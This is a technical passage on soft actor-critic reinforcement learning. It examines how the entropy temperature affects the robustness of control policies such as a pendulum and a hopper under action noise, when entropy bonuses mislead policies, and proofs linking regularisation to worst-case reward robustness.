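The pendulum task uses the same target and failure angles as before, a penalty of 90 and episodes of 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a failure, averaged over the 25 policies trained at each temperature.

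| Temperature | No noise | Noise 0.6 | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.4 | Noise 1.8 | Noise 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 73 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 26 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 66 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 85 | 61 |

All the policies are safe without noise, so testing them under the training conditions would not have shown any difference between them. With noise of 1.0, half the motor's full torque, success rises from 16 per cent at the lowest temperature to 96 per cent at the second lowest, a difference far too large to be due to random variation between seeds.

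The physics of the pendulum explains much of the failure at low temperature. The standard simulator limits torque to ±2, so noise can weaken a full inward push but can't strengthen it. With noise of 1.0, a commanded torque of 2 delivers only 1.75 on average. This is enough to balance gravity up to a lean of about 20 degrees, compared with 24 degrees without noise. Beyond 20 degrees, the pendulum falls further on average, even when the agent commands full inward torque.

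At higher temperatures, the agents hold the pendulum closer to upright, and their return falls. The reward per step is about −0.08 at 24 degrees and −0.49 upright. Over a full episode, this difference of 0.41 per step adds up to about 80 units of return, which is the most that an agent can lose through this kind of caution. Temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0 cover the interesting range because doubling the range of torques that the agent uses adds $0.69\,\alpha$ per step to the entropy bonus, which is small compared with 0.41 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and larger than it at $\alpha = 1$.

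Success under the strongest noise peaks at 66 per cent at $\alpha = 0.9$ and then drops to 61 per cent, though this drop could be chance. The standard deviation between seeds rises from 4 to 21 percentage points, which suggests a few bad training runs more than a general decline. If two of the 25 policies always fell and the others did as well as those at 0.9, the average would be 61 per cent.

### The hopper

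Gymnasium's *Hopper* is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The agent moves it forward by applying torques at three joints, with each command between −1 and 1. The agent fails when the figure leaves a set of "healthy", roughly upright postures. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The ± values in the table are standard deviations across seeds.

| Temperature | No noise | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.7 | Noise 1.0 |
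|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 59 | 31 ± 35 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 77 | 30 ± 33 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 86 | 54 ± 38 | 27 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 99 | 97 | 85 ± 29 | 64 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 99 | 92 ± 19 | 69 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 98 | 95 ± 11 | 76 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 89 | 85 | 83 ± 33 | 70 | 48 |

The trend is the same as for the pendulum but much less regular. With noise of 0.5, success is about the same at temperatures 0.1 and 0.3, and it is higher at 0.4 (67 per cent, not shown in the table) than at 0.5. With spreads of 35 points, the average of 25 seeds has a standard error of about 7 points, so differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little. The rise from about 30 per cent at the low temperatures to over 90 per cent at 0.8 and 0.9 is much larger than this error.

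At $\alpha = 1.0$ and the strongest noise, the average is 48 per cent and the standard deviation is 43 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 50, which would occur only if every policy either always succeeded or always failed. So most of the policies must have been close to one extreme or the other.

Massiani and colleagues saw two kinds of behaviour in agents trained at high temperatures. Some hop forward slowly, with a smaller gait than at low temperatures. Others stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy, which by default is 1 per step. Standing still may well be the safest thing a hopper can do, and the table counts it as a success. The success rates therefore overstate how well the method produces a robot that hops safely. Average return falls as the temperature rises, but it combines both kinds of agent, so it doesn't show how much robustness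 the hopping ones gained.

The lower success without noise at $\alpha = 1.0$, 89 per cent, has at least two possible causes. Massiani and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to poor solutions found during learning. But they kept the penalty fixed, so the ratio $p/\alpha$ fell by a factor of ten between the lowest and highest temperatures, and the penalty may have become too small. Ending the episode at failure counteracts a weak penalty, because the agent then loses its future entropy bonus. Repeating the runs at $\alpha = 1.0$ with a larger penalty would help separate the two explanations.

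Anyone repeating the runs will first have to work out which penalty was used, because Massiani and colleagues give it as 500 in the text and 300 in their table of settings. The instructions for their code, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, list the temperatures and seeds but not the penalty. The comparison between temperatures is still valid if every run used the same penalty.

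### What these tests leave out

The experiments compare SAC only with itself, not with an agent trained without an entropy bonus, a constrained algorithm or an agent trained against an adversary. They also don't test simpler ways to make the pendulum stand straighter, such as moving the target from 40 degrees to 10 or declaring failure at 17 degrees. An entropy bonus is more useful than these changes if it finds a safe region the designer doesn't know, or if it gives more robustness for the same loss of return, but the tests don't measure either.

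The noise is also fairly mild, because it is independent from one step to the next and so largely averages out. With noise of 1.0, the average disturbance over ten steps has a standard deviation of only 0.18. A steady wind with a torque of 1 would constantly push the pendulum the same way, and an adversary would choose the worst moment to push. The *Environment Disruptor* in Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, changes the dynamics or the reward from those in training, for example by making the pendulum's rod heavier.

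Every pendulum episode starts upright and at rest. In the theory, the constraint must hold from every state in the viability kernel, including those where the pendulum is already leaning and moving outward, but the tests don't start from such states.

Massiani and colleagues picked the best network in each run by its noise-free objective. They didn't select directly for robustness, so the choice of checkpoint matters less than it may seem to. But the results apply to these best networks, and a designer who keeps the last network from a run may do worse.

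### Other measurements of temperature and robustness

The closest comparison is a bachelor's thesis on simulated motorway driving, *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025). Polovina trained SAC at four fixed temperatures and with automatic tuning, on a four-lane road with 20 other vehicles. The harder of the two tests had two lanes, aggressive drivers and between 10 and 130 vehicles.

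| Temperature | Crash rate, original road (%) | Crash rate, harder road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22 | 64–71 |
| 0.05 | 2–4 | 4–16 |
| 0.2 | 0–2 | 10–16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0–4 |
| Automatic | 0–2 | 0–3 |

The ranges cover four traffic densities. (The thesis describes the first agent's crash rate on the original road as near zero, which contradicts its own table.) The agent with temperature 0.9 levelled off at a lower reward in training than the agents with 0.05 and 0.2, but earned more than both in every test. This supports the pattern in the pendulum and hopper results, but under changed traffic instead of action noise.

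However, Polovina averaged the actions of five networks at every step. This average is often steadier than a single network, so one agent alone might crash more often. With only one group of five per temperature, the crash rates also don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs.

Two other standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, also accept an entropy bonus, but typically apply it to the current action and not to the values of later states. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained A2C agents to cross an empty grid and then added obstacles. With small obstacles scattered across the grid, agents trained with an entropy bonus reached the goal much more often than those without one. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents did clearly better if they had also received a bonus for visiting many different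 states. A bonus for random actions tends to spread the agent's behaviour around a single route, which helps little if that route is closed. These tests measure success at reaching a goal, so they concern robust performance more than robust safety.

### Automatic tuning

Most SAC software adjusts the temperature during training, using the automatic rule mentioned earlier. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* introduced the rule because the best temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, and a poor choice can badly reduce performance. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) adds that the scale of the action values often changes as the policy improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, reports that automatic tuning improved training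 stability and final performance.

The designer chooses a target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, and the algorithm takes small steps to reduce

$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x))] - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big)$$

where the average runs over states in the agent's memory. If the policy is more random than the target, $\alpha$ falls, and if it is less random, $\alpha$ rises. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this makes $\alpha$ a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that average entropy must be at least $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. It works like the multiplier for a cost budget described earlier. The usual default target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for the pendulum and −3 for the hopper.

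This target controls how random the policy is, which isn't the same as how far it stays from danger. In the earlier example of the room and the ledge, with critical actions forbidden, an agent on the ledge that chooses evenly between its two viable actions has an entropy of 0.69. If the target is 0.5, the agent can meet it on the ledge, so the algorithm keeps lowering $\alpha$ towards zero and the agent settles there for the higher reward. With a higher target, $\alpha$ stops falling while the agent still chooses the room some of the time. But the mode policy chooses the room only if the target is above about 1.04, halfway between the entropies of the two places.

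Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism in *Mind Your Entropy* that the usual rule uses only the entropy of the current step, while the agent's objective contains the discounted sum of entropy over all future steps. They train one critic for reward and another for future entropy, and adjust $\alpha$ until the sum matches a budget. Since Massiani and colleagues use the same sum to measure robustness, a designer could in principle set a desired level of robustness by choosing the budget.

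Zhan and colleagues designed the method to increase returns, though, and didn't test it under disturbances. On two walking robots that fall easily, they set a much lower entropy budget because overly random actions made the robots fall. The deployed mode policy doesn't have this problem, but the random policy has to learn without constantly falling before its mode is useful.

### Annealing

Annealing means lowering the temperature during training so that the policy explores widely at first and acts precisely at the end. Some designers use a fixed schedule. Others lower the target entropy, as in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), and let the automatic rule adjust the temperature to match.

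The optimal policy depends only on the final temperature, so robustness gained at a higher temperature can be lost. For example, if the designer lowers $\alpha$ from 2 to 1, the agent in the doorway will switch from the room to the ledge as it keeps learning, and lose its protection against noise. A noise-free test would show only that the return had improved.

Neural networks don't always follow the optimal policy this closely, and they can keep some of their earlier caution. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to control two chaotic systems. They trained ten models with each of five starting weights for the entropy bonus, including zero. The weight reached zero after a quarter of the training, so all the agents had the same objective from then on. Their robustness to noisy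 observations still depended on the starting weight. In one system, robustness increased with the starting weight across the whole range, and in the other it increased up to a point and then fell.

An entropy bonus can thus have a lasting effect on which solution the algorithm finds. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues link this to smoother policies, whose actions change less when the observation changes. But they measured how much cost rose under noise, without a failure set, and smoothness alone doesn't keep an agent away from a cliff. Automatic temperature tuning also gave the best overall results in Polovina's driving tests. Unless we know the final temperature in those runs, we can't tell whether the agent was robust despite a low temperature or because the temperature stayed high.

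A designer who wants robust safety therefore has good reason to keep the temperature fixed, as Massiani and colleagues advise. If training requires annealing, a lower limit on $\alpha$ preserves part of the effect. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) sets this limit at 0.018 for an underwater robot that follows pipelines. How high the limit must be depends on the rewards, so the designer should run the noise test at several points during annealing and stop annealing when success begins to fall.

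### Judging a claim of robust safety

A report of no failures in testing means little without the number of test episodes. If a policy completes 100 episodes without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

More episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Even if all 25 runs produce a safe policy, up to 11 per cent of future runs could produce an unsafe one. This matters to someone who wants to use the method on a new machine. Someone deploying one particular network can test it as often as necessary, and the other 24 matter much less. In either case, the worst run is worth reporting along with the average, since the average can be 92 per cent even when one policy nearly always fails.

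The success rate should also be reported alongside the return, preferably for each policy separately, and the score of an agent that does nothing. If a motionless hopper survives as often as the trained one, survival alone doesn't show that the robot can do its task safely. Ashlag and colleagues gave each method the strongest bonus that reduced its normal performance by less than 5 per cent, and only then compared robustness. The same rule would show whether an entropy bonus does better than simply moving the pendulum's target.

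If the designer tests ten temperatures under noise and reports the best result, luck will have inflated that result somewhat, as it may have done for the pendulum at $\alpha = 0.9$. The designer can remove this bias by training new policies at the chosen temperature and testing them with new noise.

Finally, a claim of robustness should name the disturbance and how large it can be before the policy fails. The pendulum agents trained at $\alpha = 0.5$ never fell at noise of 1.4 but fell in 58 per cent of episodes at 2.0. A test that stopped at 1.4 would have made them look as robust as the agents trained at $\alpha = 0.9$.

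## Tasks on which an entropy bonus leads towards failure

The pendulum agent can stay away from the edge of the viability kernel by giving up some return. In other tasks, the agent can succeed only by passing through states where few actions work. Zhang, Chang and Gao show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) that an entropy bonus steers the agent away from those states too, sometimes into states from which it cannot succeed.

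### A good state with few working actions

The paper's smallest example has two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. In the start state, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1 and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The episode ends after the second action. The best policy picks a negative number first and then a number within 0.1 of zero.

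With continuous actions, the soft value of a state is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of an integral over actions. At $\alpha = 1$, the two states have the values

$$V_{\text{good}} = \ln\left(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\right) = 1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.61$$
$$V_{\text{bad}} = \ln\left(2\,e^{-1}\right) = -1 + \ln 2 = -0.31$$

Discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$, the good state is worth −0.603 in the start state and the bad state −0.304, so the agent prefers the bad state even though it earns 2 less there. This happens because only a tenth of the action range works in the good state. Keeping to that tenth lowers the agent's entropy by ln 10 = 2.30, more than the 2 it gains in reward. The penalty of 20 for a miss has almost no influence, because the softmax policy misses less than once in a hundred million tries.

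The preference reverses at a temperature of $\alpha = 2/\ln 10 \approx 0.87$. At $\alpha = 1$, the designer could also restore the right choice by raising the loss in the bad state from 1 to more than $\ln 10 - 1 \approx 1.30$.

These figures follow the paper's calculation for the example, which does not discount the final reward on reaching the good or bad state. If that reward is discounted, as in a general lemma in the same paper, the state values are −0.62 and −0.30, the temperature is 0.86 and the required loss is 1.33.

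The exact softmax policy chooses the bad state only 57 per cent of the time, but its mode policy always chooses it. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the example, almost all trajectories ended in the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good one. SAC's normal distribution makes the problem worse because it must be narrower than the interval to hit it reliably, which lowers its entropy further. Even with the best normal distribution, the objective favours the good state only below a temperature of about 0.73.

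### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to a construction that they call an entropic bifurcation extension. Take any task with continuous actions and pick a state $x$. Between $x$ and each possible next state $x'$, insert a new state. Some actions in the new state, filling a range of width $w_1$, lead on to $x'$. The others, of width $w_2$, lead to a dead end. If moving on has the value $q_1$ and the dead end has the value $q_2$, the soft value of the inserted state is

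$$\alpha \ln\left( w_1 e^{q_1/\alpha} + w_2 e^{q_2/\alpha} \right)$$

One can set this to any number by choosing the two widths and the reward at the dead end. The construction also gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)V(x')$ for moving on, which offsets the discounting from the extra step. The ordinary optimal policy in the original states stays the same as long as the dead end is worth less than moving on.

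The theorem states that the entropy-regularised optimal policy at $x$ can then follow any chosen distribution over actions, while the policy in all other original states is unchanged. A corollary applies the construction to every state at once. The entropy-regularised optimum can then perform as badly as the worst policy in the original task, although the ordinary optimum performs as well as before. Better exploration or longer training would not help, because this is the policy the algorithm is meant to converge to.

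"Any distribution" is slightly too strong. The construction inserts one state for each next state, so two actions with the same reward and next state always get the same soft value and probability. The proof works if the dynamics are deterministic and each action leads to a different next state.

For every temperature above zero, the theorem gives a task in which the entropy bonus leads the agent towards failure. Because the task is constructed for that temperature, the theorem does not show that ordinary tasks have this problem. In a single choice between two next states, the agent prefers the one that earns $D$ less only if that state has more than $e^{D/\alpha}$ times the other's volume of working actions. For $D = 2$, this threshold is 7.4 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

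Such ratios are easier to reach when an action has several components. If each of four rotor speeds must lie within a particular tenth of its range, only one ten-thousandth of the action space works, and the agent gives up $9.2\,\alpha$ of entropy bonus per step.

In any fixed task with finitely many actions, a low enough temperature $\alpha$ makes the return lost to the entropy bonus negligible. The entropy-regularised optimum has a return at most $\alpha \ln|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$ below the ordinary optimum's, because the entropy bonus can't add more than that. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss in a finite task shrinks much faster, roughly as $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, where $\Delta$ depends on the task. But at such a low temperature, the agent may no longer keep its distance from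 the constraint.

### SAC and PPO on six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five seeds per task. PPO did better on three tasks:

- A wheeled vehicle has to follow a curved track at high speed, with a model that includes tyre slip. The agent controls steering and throttle.
- A quadrotor has to follow a path after small disturbances at the start. The agent sets the speeds of all four rotors.
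- A simulated four-legged robot, based on the open-source OpenCat project, has to walk. The agent controls eight joints.

SAC did well on a simplified quadrotor task in which the agent controls only thrust and pitch. The agent has fewer action components to get right at once, but the dynamics are also easier in other ways.

To find out whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on SAC's data to estimate the plain action value, which is the reward the current policy will collect, excluding the entropy bonus. They then examined states close to failure. In one, where the vehicle is leaving the track, the soft values, which include the bonus, are high over a broad region of actions, and SAC's action takes the vehicle further off. The plain values are high only in a small region of actions that brake and steer the vehicle back, and PPO's action lies in that region.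 The quadrotor results are similar. SAC gives too little upward thrust, while the plain values are higher for actions with more thrust from the back rotor.

SAC clearly outperformed PPO on the other three tasks. In one of them, *Obstacle2D*, the agent must reach a goal behind a wall and is rewarded for getting closer. The PPO agent moves up to the wall and stays there, and its policy becomes less and less random until it no longer tries going around. In the hopper task, the SAC agent leans forward into a risky posture that has a lower plain value at that stage of training but leads to better hopping later.

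The third is the acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow, which has to swing up and balance. Both algorithms swing it up, but PPO repeatedly lets it fall, while SAC applies the right torque to steady it. Balancing an acrobot also takes precision, so the need for precise actions is not enough to predict that SAC will do worse than PPO.

An entropy bonus can help training enough to outweigh the worse optimum it creates. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a small grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. Even with exact gradients, about a quarter of the runs ended at the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually removed it, none did. They found that randomness in the policy can connect separate local optima, but only in some environments.

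SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, and explanations based on other differences have held up well on legged robots. *Bridging the Gap* traces SAC's poor results on these robots to badly chosen action limits, time limits that the algorithm treats as failures, and rewards that take too long to affect the value estimates of earlier states. With these problems corrected and the entropy bonus kept, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids. However, the entropy temperature started at only 0.001, and the paper does not establish when entropy helps or hurts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, report that a larger and more stable version of SAC outperforms PPO across more than 60 tasks. Its biggest gains are on tasks with many action components, such as handling objects with a robotic hand.

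Yu and colleagues changed only the entropy bonus, comparing standard SAC with a version that leaves entropy out of the critic's values. They tested both on four tasks with a robot arm, and standard SAC was much worse at pushing a box to a target and at picking one up. These episodes don't end early, so the agent could not have been prolonging them to collect entropy. On the pushing task, subtracting the average bonus fixed the problem, which suggests that the changing size of the bonus had disturbed learning. On the picking task, it helped only partly, so the bonus probably also drew the agent towards the wrong behaviour. On four standard walking and running tasks, the versions performed about equally.

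### Using the entropy bonus only in some states

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation with a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both critics throughout. At each update, it samples several actions in a state and compares their soft and plain values. The actor learns from the soft values if the two sets are similar, and from the plain values otherwise. Automatic temperature tuning, by contrast, applies one temperature to every state.

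The table gives the average return and its standard deviation. Higher is better, so a return of −248 beats one of −475.

| Task | SAC, temperature 0.2 | SAC, automatic temperature | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2004 ± 868 | −1552 ± 637 | −1250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3484 ± 324 | 2572 ± 901 | 3285 ± 958 |

The result is clearest on the quadrotor, with about half the loss and much less variation. On the vehicle task, the spread is almost as large as the improvement. On the hopper, the average is slightly lower than with ordinary SAC, and the spread is three times as large. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor, and it did not beat PPO on the tasks where SAC had struggled. The same switch between critics also improved soft Q-learning, another entropy-regularised algorithm, on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

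Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm. It requires comparing the two sets of values across the whole action space in each state, which they consider unrealistic in high dimensions. They also warn that adapting the entropy may cancel its benefits.

A further weakness is that the similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, barely changes when all the values are large and have the same sign. Suppose two actions have plain values of −100 and −101, and soft values of −99 and −98. The entropy bonus has reversed their order, but the cosine is still 0.99995. Comparing the rankings would detect the reversal.

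A related remedy from research on language models restricts the bonus to some actions instead of some states. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, few of which make sense at any point, and one bad token can ruin a long argument. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that if a bonus moves a probability $\varepsilon$ to invalid tokens at each step, an answer of $T$ tokens stays valid with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that probability is 60 per cent for 512 tokens and 1.7 per cent for 4,096.

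In their experiments with a small model, a weak bonus improved accuracy on mathematics problems when answers were limited to 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried reduced accuracy. They therefore reward randomness only among tokens to which the model already assigns substantial probability. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar restriction. Here the random choices themselves cause the harm, whereas in the two-decision example the agent avoids a state because that state requires a precise choice.

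### What a failure penalty can repair

In the two-decision example, a designer could count both bad endings as failures. The bad state would then lie outside the viability kernel, and the trouble would be that failing there costs only 1. Adding a penalty $p$ to both failures makes the good state the most probable choice when

$$p > \alpha \ln 10 - 2$$

The required penalty is 0.30 at $\alpha = 1$ and 9.5 at $\alpha = 5$, so it again grows with the temperature. At $\alpha = 1$, a penalty of about 5 reduces the probability of choosing the bad state to 1 per cent. The approximation theorem of Massiani and colleagues guarantees that a large enough penalty exists for any other task that meets its assumptions.

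The vehicle and quadrotor rewards contain no failure penalty. They subtract the distance from a moving target and the deviation from the track or the tilt. The experiments therefore don't show whether SAC would still have failed if straying more than some distance from the track had counted as a failure. The humanoids on which SAC beat PPO had a penalty of 200 for failing and the four-legged robots had none, but their rewards also differed in other ways.

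A penalty cannot help when the alternative to the narrow passage is safe. Suppose the bad state is a harmless waiting area, where every action is allowed and the reward is 0. The agent then chooses the good state only if

$$1 + \alpha \ln 0.2 > \alpha \ln 2$$

which requires a temperature below 0.43. There is no failure in the waiting area to penalise. A larger penalty for missing the interval in the good state would not help either, because the agent already expects to hit it almost every time. The same would happen if a hard constraint ruled out every failure.

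The designer can lower the temperature or raise the reward for success above $2.30\,\alpha$. If the passage takes ten steps, each with a tenth of the action range available, the reward must exceed about $23\,\alpha$, ignoring discounting. Making the working interval ten times narrower raises the required reward by another $2.30\,\alpha$ per step.

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that too high a temperature can keep the mode policy from completing a task if the route to the goal is inherently risky, and some of their hoppers stood still. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's aim. An agent that stays in the waiting area meets the safety constraint, and under strong action noise staying may even be right. But if the task has to be done, the agent must enter a state where noise is dangerous, and the entropy bonus that makes it robust elsewhere discourages this.

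### Signs of harmful entropy in training

An idle agent is the most visible sign that the entropy bonus is causing failure, but too large a failure penalty can also make an agent idle. The designer can check by retraining with a lower temperature and the same penalty. If the agent then starts doing the task, the entropy bonus was probably the cause. In an episodic task, another warning is a value estimate that rises while the task return does not, as Yu and colleagues saw in their five-position chain.

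Training a second critic without the entropy bonus shows where the bonus causes problems. If this critic learns accurately from the same data, the difference between an action's soft value (with entropy) and its plain value (without) is the weighted entropy that the agent expects to collect later. A large difference is harmless if it is the same for every action, but it matters when the two critics rank the actions differently, especially in the last states before a failure.

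The entropy bonus can cause harm even when the critics agree, because the plain critic evaluates the current policy, not the best one. In the good state of the two-decision example, a policy centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 would miss the interval about a third of the time. The plain value of the good state would then be about −5.7, lower than that of the bad state, so both critics would rank the two states in the wrong order.

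Starting some test episodes inside the narrow passage can also help show why an agent fails. Zhang and colleagues' SAC agent learned almost exactly the right action in the good state of their example, with a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.027, but it hardly ever went there. An agent that succeeds from inside the passage but never enters it already has the necessary skill, so more practice inside is unlikely to help. If the agent also fails from inside, it may not have explored enough, and lowering the temperature could make that worse.

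Finally, the designer can train at several temperatures, with a sufficient penalty at each. If the agent completes the task only at low temperatures, and those policies fail under the expected noise, no temperature will give both task completion and robustness to that noise. Changing the task may then work better than further tuning. The designer could, for example, widen the passage, slow the approach or give the robot a stronger motor.

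## Which disturbances an entropy bonus is proved to cover

In the pendulum and hopper tests, agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger noise, but the tests cover only the disturbances tried. Several papers prove that an entropy bonus protects the return against a set of disturbances. In these proofs, an adversary sees the policy and then makes the most harmful change that a limited budget allows. The protection is exact when the adversary changes the rewards, but there is only a lower bound, often a very low one, when it changes the dynamics. None of the proofs involves a failure set, so any conclusion about safety needs a further step.

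### Changed rewards

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) show that the entropy-regularised objective is a worst-case return. They fix the temperature at 1, and Ashlag and colleagues extend the result to any temperature $\alpha$ and an explicit budget $B$.

Take a single state with $n$ actions. The adversary replaces each reward $r(a)$ by $\tilde r(a)$, which lowers it by $\Delta(a) = r(a) - \tilde r(a)$. The budget allows every change with

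$$\alpha \ln\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha} \right) \le B$$

The left side is a kind of average of the reductions that gives extra weight to the large ones. The worst expected reward for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\min_{\tilde r}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \alpha \ln n - B$$

The proof reuses the algebra behind the soft value, which showed that expected value plus weighted entropy never exceeds the logarithmic term. With $\Delta$ in place of the action values, this gives

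$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) \le \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha} - \alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi) \le B + \alpha \ln n - \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The adversary reaches this limit with $\Delta(a) = \alpha \ln(n\,\pi(a)) + B$, which reduces the reward most for the actions the agent chooses most often. The terms $\alpha \ln n$ and $B$ are the same for every policy, so the softmax policy has the highest worst-case expected reward whatever the budget.

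Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theorem with two actions that earn rewards of 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, the formula gives the following:

| Policy | Probability of the better action | Normal reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 1 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The adversary changes both rewards to 1.12 when the agent uses the softmax policy. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can lower that action's reward by 1.19, because raising the unused action's reward frees up budget without benefiting the agent.

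Over many steps, the budget limits the discounted sum of these averages along the agent's trajectory, and the worst-case return is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[S] - \frac{\alpha \ln n}{1-\gamma} - B$$

Ashlag and colleagues prove for a related bonus that, with a fixed budget, a higher temperature enlarges the set of changes covered, and they expect the same to hold here. In the two-action example, if the adversary lowers only one reward, the largest reduction allowed is 0.5 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$, and 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, when only the plain average has to stay within the budget.

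In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine report the opposite, that a higher temperature shrinks the set. The two results hold different quantities fixed. The appendix keeps $B + \alpha \ln n$ at zero, so the budget $B$ is negative and falls as the temperature $\alpha$ rises. The adversary then has to raise the rewards, and by more at higher temperatures. The effect of temperature on the size of the set therefore depends on how the budget changes with it.

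The guarantee also holds for large budgets, but each unit of budget lowers the guaranteed return by one unit. Suppose a new hazard lowers the reward of one of four actions by 90. At $\alpha = 1$ the budget must be 88.6 to cover it, so the guaranteed return falls by almost the full 90.

### The general duality

Entropy is one case of a general rule. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, consider any convex penalty $\Omega$ on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They prove that

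$$\max_\pi \left[ \mathbb{E}[G] - \Omega(\pi) \right] = \min_{\tilde r} \left[ \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\tilde G] + \Omega^*(r - \tilde r) \right]$$

where $\tilde G$ is the return under the changed reward. The adversary can choose any reward but pays a price $\Omega^*$ for departing from the given one, and the regulariser determines this price. In the two-action example, the adversary does best by setting both rewards to 1.62. At that point the price is zero, and 1.62 is also the regularised objective, $1.73 + 0.58 - \ln 2$.

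Husain and colleagues add that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. For entropy, this property is weaker than it may appear, because every policy is optimal for that reward. Their formula for the reward is $\tilde r(x,a) = V(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$ for some function $V$, which makes every action in a state equally good. The softmax policy differs from the others in that no adversary can push its result any lower.

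*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes which reward changes a wider family of regularisers covers. The family includes Tsallis entropy, so a designer who uses it to remove critical actions completely still gets a guarantee against some reward changes.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that, for uncertain dynamics, the duality needs a regulariser that depends on the value function as well as the policy. Suppose a gust makes a fall one percentage point more likely. The agent loses 1 unit of value if a fallen state is worth 100 less than an upright one, and 100 units if it is worth 10,000 less. A given policy has the same entropy in both cases, so entropy cannot reflect the size of the loss. The extended paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision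 Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), develops learning algorithms that use the value-dependent regulariser.

Ashlag and colleagues rule out an exact match for every bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics. Their proof uses a task with the same reward in every state. Changing the dynamics of this task cannot affect the return, so an exact bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

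Uncertain dynamics are also computationally harder to handle than uncertain costs. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent reliably finds near-optimal policies when only the costs are uncertain, but can get stuck with just two possible sets of dynamics. In the paper's three-state example, it stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. For general finite sets of dynamics, and for robust problems with constraints, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard.

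### Changed dynamics

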